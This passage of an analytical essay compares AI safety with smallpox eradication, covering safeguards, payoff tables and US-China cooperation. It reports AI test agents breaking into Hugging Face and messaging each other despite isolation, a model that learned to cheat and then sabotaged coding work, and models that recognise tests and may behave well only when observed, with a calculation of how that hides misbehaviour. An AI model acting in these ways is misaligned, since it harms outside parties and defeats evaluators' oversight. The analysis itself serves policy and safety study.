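AI developers also lack an agreed way to judge whether a safeguard works, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Vaccine laboratories, by contrast, could test against WHO's standard.

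AI safety does not yet share this feature of smallpox. Developers have measures that help, but none that a newcomer could copy today and rely on for next year's models.

### Cheap and simple enough for everyone

Software is much easier to distribute than vaccine, because people can copy it at almost no cost and do not have to protect it from heat. Some safeguards also need very little computing power. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already had working defences against each class. It used those defences to write a minimum standard for frontier models. This suggests that developers with weak safeguards in 2026 were in much the same position as the vaccine producers of 1967 who had not adopted a method that Collier had worked out 14 years earlier.

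But the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence, whereas an illiterate vaccinator could easily learn to use the smallpox needle. Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety measures require advanced AI or help to produce it. For example, a better understanding of how a model works may help researchers both supervise it and build a more powerful one. A developer or government may then refuse to share the safety measure for fear of strengthening a rival, a reason no country had to withhold smallpox vaccine.

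The paradox applies to some safety work more than others. Blomquist and colleagues consider shutdown mechanisms, access controls, testing protocols and incident response plans fairly easy to separate from capabilities work. Research on giving a model the right goals is much harder to separate. AI safety therefore partly shares this feature, mainly for the simpler measures.

### Failures that people can see

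In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The failure resembled a case of smallpox in that it harmed someone outside the test and left enough evidence for investigators to work out what had happened.

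Other AI failures are more like yaws or polio, which people can carry without symptoms. Gleave describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. When researchers later used the model as a coding agent, it sabotaged work in ways that would make future cheating easier and that an ordinary user might not have noticed.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a replay of a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output mentioned being in a test more often. They may have attacked less because they were safer, because they had detected the test, or both.

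A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks. It recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, so the share of tests in which it misbehaves is

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or one in 200. By coincidence, this is also the share of polio infections that cause paralysis. An evaluator who runs 100 tests has a 61 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, although the model would misbehave about five times in 100 real tasks.

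Evaluators can look for other evidence, such as a model's written reasoning or its internal activity. Polio workers similarly test sewage, though this is slower and less certain than looking for a smallpox rash. AI safety partly shares smallpox eradication's ease of detection, since outsiders can detect break-ins and many jailbreaks but may miss a model that behaves well only when observed.

### Models out of reach

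Once the last patient had recovered, the smallpox virus survived only in laboratories, because no animal carried it. AI models are much harder to confine. After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy forever, and safety measures the developer invents later do not change that copy. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, warns that people can get such models anonymously and alter them freely. It adds that many AI laboratories outside the United States have not committed to the standards OpenAI and Anthropic have described for biological risks.

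Models from outside the United States are also widely used. Yang reports that Chinese models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority by September. A rule that covered only American companies would miss all of the traffic to Chinese models.

Unreleased models are another possible reservoir. A developer may use a model internally for months before outsiders can examine it. California will receive summaries of the risks from such use, but it must rely largely on what developers report.

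This problem could plausibly stay manageable. Training a new frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and large data centres are hard to hide. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that controls on computing could help enforce an international agreement, although it found that governments had done little to create them. Old models may also become less dangerous as people repair the software that those models could attack, whereas the forgotten vials of smallpox virus became more dangerous as the public's immunity faded.

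But controls on new training cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. AI safety does not share this feature of smallpox, and each new open-weight release widens the difference.

### Work that never ends

Countries could stop vaccinating after eradication, and this was much of what made it such a good investment. AI developers have to test and protect every new model, with no date after which they can stop. Suppose that a safety measure costs US$20 million. If the developer pays once, that is the whole cost. If it pays every year for ever, the cost at a discount rate of 3 percent is

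20 / 0.03 ≈ US$667 million

in today's money, about 33 times as much.

Some of the work could still end. Gleave expects AI to make it cheaper to move old programs into safer programming languages and to prove mathematically that important software works as intended. Once engineers remove a flaw this way, attackers can't use it again, so society may need fewer restrictions on models that can find flaws. An alignment method that kept working as models became more capable would save even more effort, though each developer would still have to apply it to each new model.

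For now, AI safety resembles the control of a disease more than its eradication, so it does not share this feature.

### What a developer gains by adopting

Gleave points to the spread of training on human feedback and urges researchers to develop other safety methods that also make models better. Many customers might prefer a slightly less capable model that does not lie about whether it has finished a task, but they currently cannot easily tell which models are more honest. Public comparisons of honesty could give developers a commercial reason to improve it.

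Other measures mainly protect people who are not customers. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a company pays the full cost of such a measure but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little. AI safety therefore partly shares this feature with smallpox eradication, since only some measures benefit the company that adopts them.

A small example with invented numbers shows when that gain is enough. Two identical developers are deciding whether to adopt a safety measure. Let C be the yearly cost of adopting it, B the loss that a developer avoids for itself, and W the loss that it spares the other developer, all in millions of dollars. If the two would cause separate accidents, a developer that adopts changes its own position by

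B − C,

whatever its rival does. If both adopt, each is better off by

B + W − C.

When B is greater than C, each developer adopts without any agreement. When C is between B and B + W, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both adopted, but each does better by leaving adoption to the other.

The result changes if carelessness by either developer would cause the same disaster for both, such as an accident after which governments shut down the whole industry. Each developer then avoids the loss only if both adopt the safety measures, which makes adoption a coordination game.

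In the table, C is always 10, and each developer avoids losses of 12 in total if both adopt. The numbers show how much better or worse off one developer is than if neither adopted.

| Case | It adopts alone | Only its rival adopts | Both adopt | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents, B = 11 and W = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both adopt |
| Separate accidents, B = 4 and W = 8 | −6 | 8 | 2 | Neither adopts |
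| One shared disaster | −10 | 0 | 2 | Both or neither |
| Shared disaster, and a careless developer takes customers worth 5 from a careful one | −15 | 5 | 2 | Neither adopts |

In every row, both developers gain 2 if they both adopt safety measures, but the first row is the only one where they do so without help. In the third row, they need to trust each other. In the second and fourth rows, trust is not enough, because each developer gains by being the only careless one.

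A penalty for not adopting can change this. In the second row, a developer loses US$6 million a year by adopting, so both would adopt if the penalty were more than that. New York's US$1 million fine for a first violation is too small. In the fourth row, a penalty of more than US$3 million would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because a developer that didn't adopt when the other did would keep less than the US$2 million it gets when both adopt.

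The table leaves out losses to the public. If each careless developer caused US$100 million of damage to other people, adoption would be worth far more to the world in every row, but the developers' own incentives would stay the same. Barrett's last country with a disease has the same problem, because its own incentives don't include the benefits of eradication to other countries.

Numbers matter too. In the coordination game, a developer that adopts expects to gain 12 times the probability that all the others adopt, less the cost of 10. It should therefore adopt only if that probability is above 10/12, or 83 percent. With one rival, it needs to be 83 percent sure of that rival. With eight rivals who decide independently, it needs to be almost 98 percent sure of each one:

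0.977⁸ ≈ 0.83.

Each new entrant raises the amount of assurance required. Countries such as India needed far less assurance to fight smallpox, because most of their benefit came from preventing infections among their own people.

### Whether one careless developer is enough

The third row of the table depends on safety being a weakest-link good, and the best evidence that it is comes from misuse. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way around the safeguards on each of the four models, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Someone refused by one model can try another, so better safeguards on the strongest model do little good while a comparably capable model remains easy to misuse. Gleave says that, for many risks, people are "only as safe as the least safe model".

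That argument applies only to models capable enough to cause serious harm. It also assumes that no other defense would prevent the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that the main approach to catastrophic risk be resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. Smallpox offers some support for this view. Countries that had eliminated the disease could contain imported cases, so one endemic country could prevent eradication without causing an epidemic everywhere.

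Suppose there are nine developers. A careful one has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a serious incident, and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. If one of the nine is careless, the chance of at least one incident in a year is

1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.80 ≈ 26 percent.

The next table shows what happens if somebody improves one part of the system.

| Situation | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|
| One careless developer, eight careful | 26% |
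| The eight careful developers become perfectly safe | 20% |
| The careless developer becomes careful | 9% |
| Nobody changes, but outside defences stop three-quarters of incidents | 7% |

Improving the careless developer helps far more than perfecting the other eight, as expected if AI safety is close to a weakest-link good. Good outside defences help slightly more, even if the careless developer never changes. This result depends on the defences failing independently of the models. If an AI system that escapes its developer's control is also good at defeating outside defences, they will stop far fewer than three-quarters of incidents.

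Defences also work better against some dangers than others. Gleave thinks the right response to AI-assisted cyberattacks is to find and fix flaws in software, but that safeguards in the models matter more for biological weapons, because people are "a lot more expensive and harder to patch than software". Biological misuse therefore fits the weakest-link description quite well, whereas strong defences against cyberattacks can make up for some carelessness by developers.

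The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had the second-highest overall safety score in the Future of Life Institute's index. Even a developer that is generally among the most careful can be the weakest link on a particular day, so watching only the companies with poor scores would be a mistake.

### Money from outside

Foreign money helped countries where smallpox was endemic buy things they could not easily afford, such as vehicles, petrol and vaccine. Frontier AI developers can generally pay for their own safeguards. They worry more about losing business to a less careful rival, and donors are unlikely to compensate a large company for that.

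Outsiders already pay for some AI safety research and testing, including work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, and the AI Security Institute, which the British government funds. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on breakthroughs that everyone could then use. They also note that a great power may benefit enough from a public good to provide it even if others don't contribute. The United States was in this position with smallpox but still opposed the budget in 1966, so a government may refuse to pay even when it would gain from doing so.

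Poorer countries may need a different kind of help. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements could slow these countries' access to AI, and that their governments may resist rules written by the countries that lead the industry. The smallpox programme mostly avoided this conflict because vaccination directly protected the people who received it. Some outside money is available for AI safety, but mainly for research and testing.

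### A body that rivals trust

WHO could not compel any government, but it had a yearly assembly, compulsory dues, regional offices and a place where Soviet and American specialists could work together. AI has no similar institution. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed a channel through which each could warn the other of serious incidents. Yang describes the channel as little more than an open line between the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff.

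Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists questions the US-China dialogue has to settle, including who should attend, how to handle open-weight models and whether to bring in other countries. The choice of attendees matters, since Brookings judges that the delegations to an earlier meeting in Geneva, in May 2024, were badly matched.

Scientists have made more progress than governments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists points on which researchers from around the world agree, including that coalitions can often deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries. It also recommends that policymakers get more evidence about risks from frontier developers, but it has no staff to check what developers do. Blomquist and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries, who could pass on a safety method without revealing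 sensitive details.

AI safety does not yet have a body comparable to WHO's smallpox unit. An effective one could start small, since the WHO unit had only ten people for most of the campaign, but it would need standing technical staff and the trust of both the United States and China.

### Rivals who both benefit

The United States and the Soviet Union both gained from the end of smallpox, and neither lost influence or military strength when the other helped. Writers disagree about whether AI offers the United States and China a similar bargain. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race to build AI with broadly human abilities as a prisoner's dilemma. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.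 For the two countries, the benefit of cooperating would partly be preventing disastrous mistakes, such as reckless use of AI in a conflict. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country.

The writers disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Suppose a country loses 1 by building them but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival. A country gains 1 if it alone builds them, and each country loses 1 if both do. Each is better off building them regardless of what the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is more like a stag hunt, because neither country wants to start a nuclear war if the other holds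 back.

AI probably also combines rivalry with shared interests. The United States and China each have reasons to want more capable models than the other, but neither gains if its own models escape control or help terrorists. Agreement should therefore be easier on preventing accidents and misuse than on slowing development. A country that is behind may be especially unwilling to slow down. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* notes that China appears to be trying to match the American nuclear arsenal before it negotiates limits, and describes this as the stronger parallel to the AI race.

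The two governments have already agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their presidents stated this in November 2024. According to Brookings, the two sides negotiated over when and how to announce it. They did not have to bargain over compliance, because each already thought the restraint was wise for its own reasons. This resembles the first row of the payoff table, in which each side would act alone, so it is weak evidence about harder cases.

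Rivals can also cooperate on checking each other's compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons, which helped them reach arms control agreements. AI developers will need similar methods if they are to rely on each other's promises.

AI specialists will probably have less freedom from politics than smallpox specialists had, because presidents discuss AI at their summits. AI is also closely connected with military and economic power, so officials will look for hidden advantages in any offer to share a safety method. Rivals' interests in AI safety overlap only partly.

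### The verdicts together

The table begins with the features that seem to have mattered most in other global campaigns. AI safety has none of them in full.

| Feature | What favours the comparison | What counts against it | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure that keeps working | Some safeguards against misuse have become much stronger | Models and attacks keep changing | Not yet |
| Cheap and simple to use | Software is easy to copy, and many defences already exist | The best safeguards take skill and long investment | Partly |
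| Visible failures | Outsiders can detect break-ins and many jailbreaks | Models may behave better when they recognise a test | Partly |
| Private gain from adopting | Some measures improve the product | Others mainly protect people who are not customers | Partly |
| Rivals who both benefit | Neither country wants accidents or terrorism | Each wants more capable models than the other | Partly |
| Outsiders willing to pay | Governments and charities fund research and testing | Nobody is likely to make up for lost business | Partly |
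| A trusted coordinating body | Scientists have agreed on research priorities | No permanent body has the trust of both rivals | Not yet |
| No hidden reservoir | Large training runs are hard to hide | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded | No |
| An end point | Engineers can repair some software for good | Every new model needs protection | No |
| Few parties that must act | Nine leading developers, against 31 endemic countries | New developers keep reaching dangerous capabilities | Partly |
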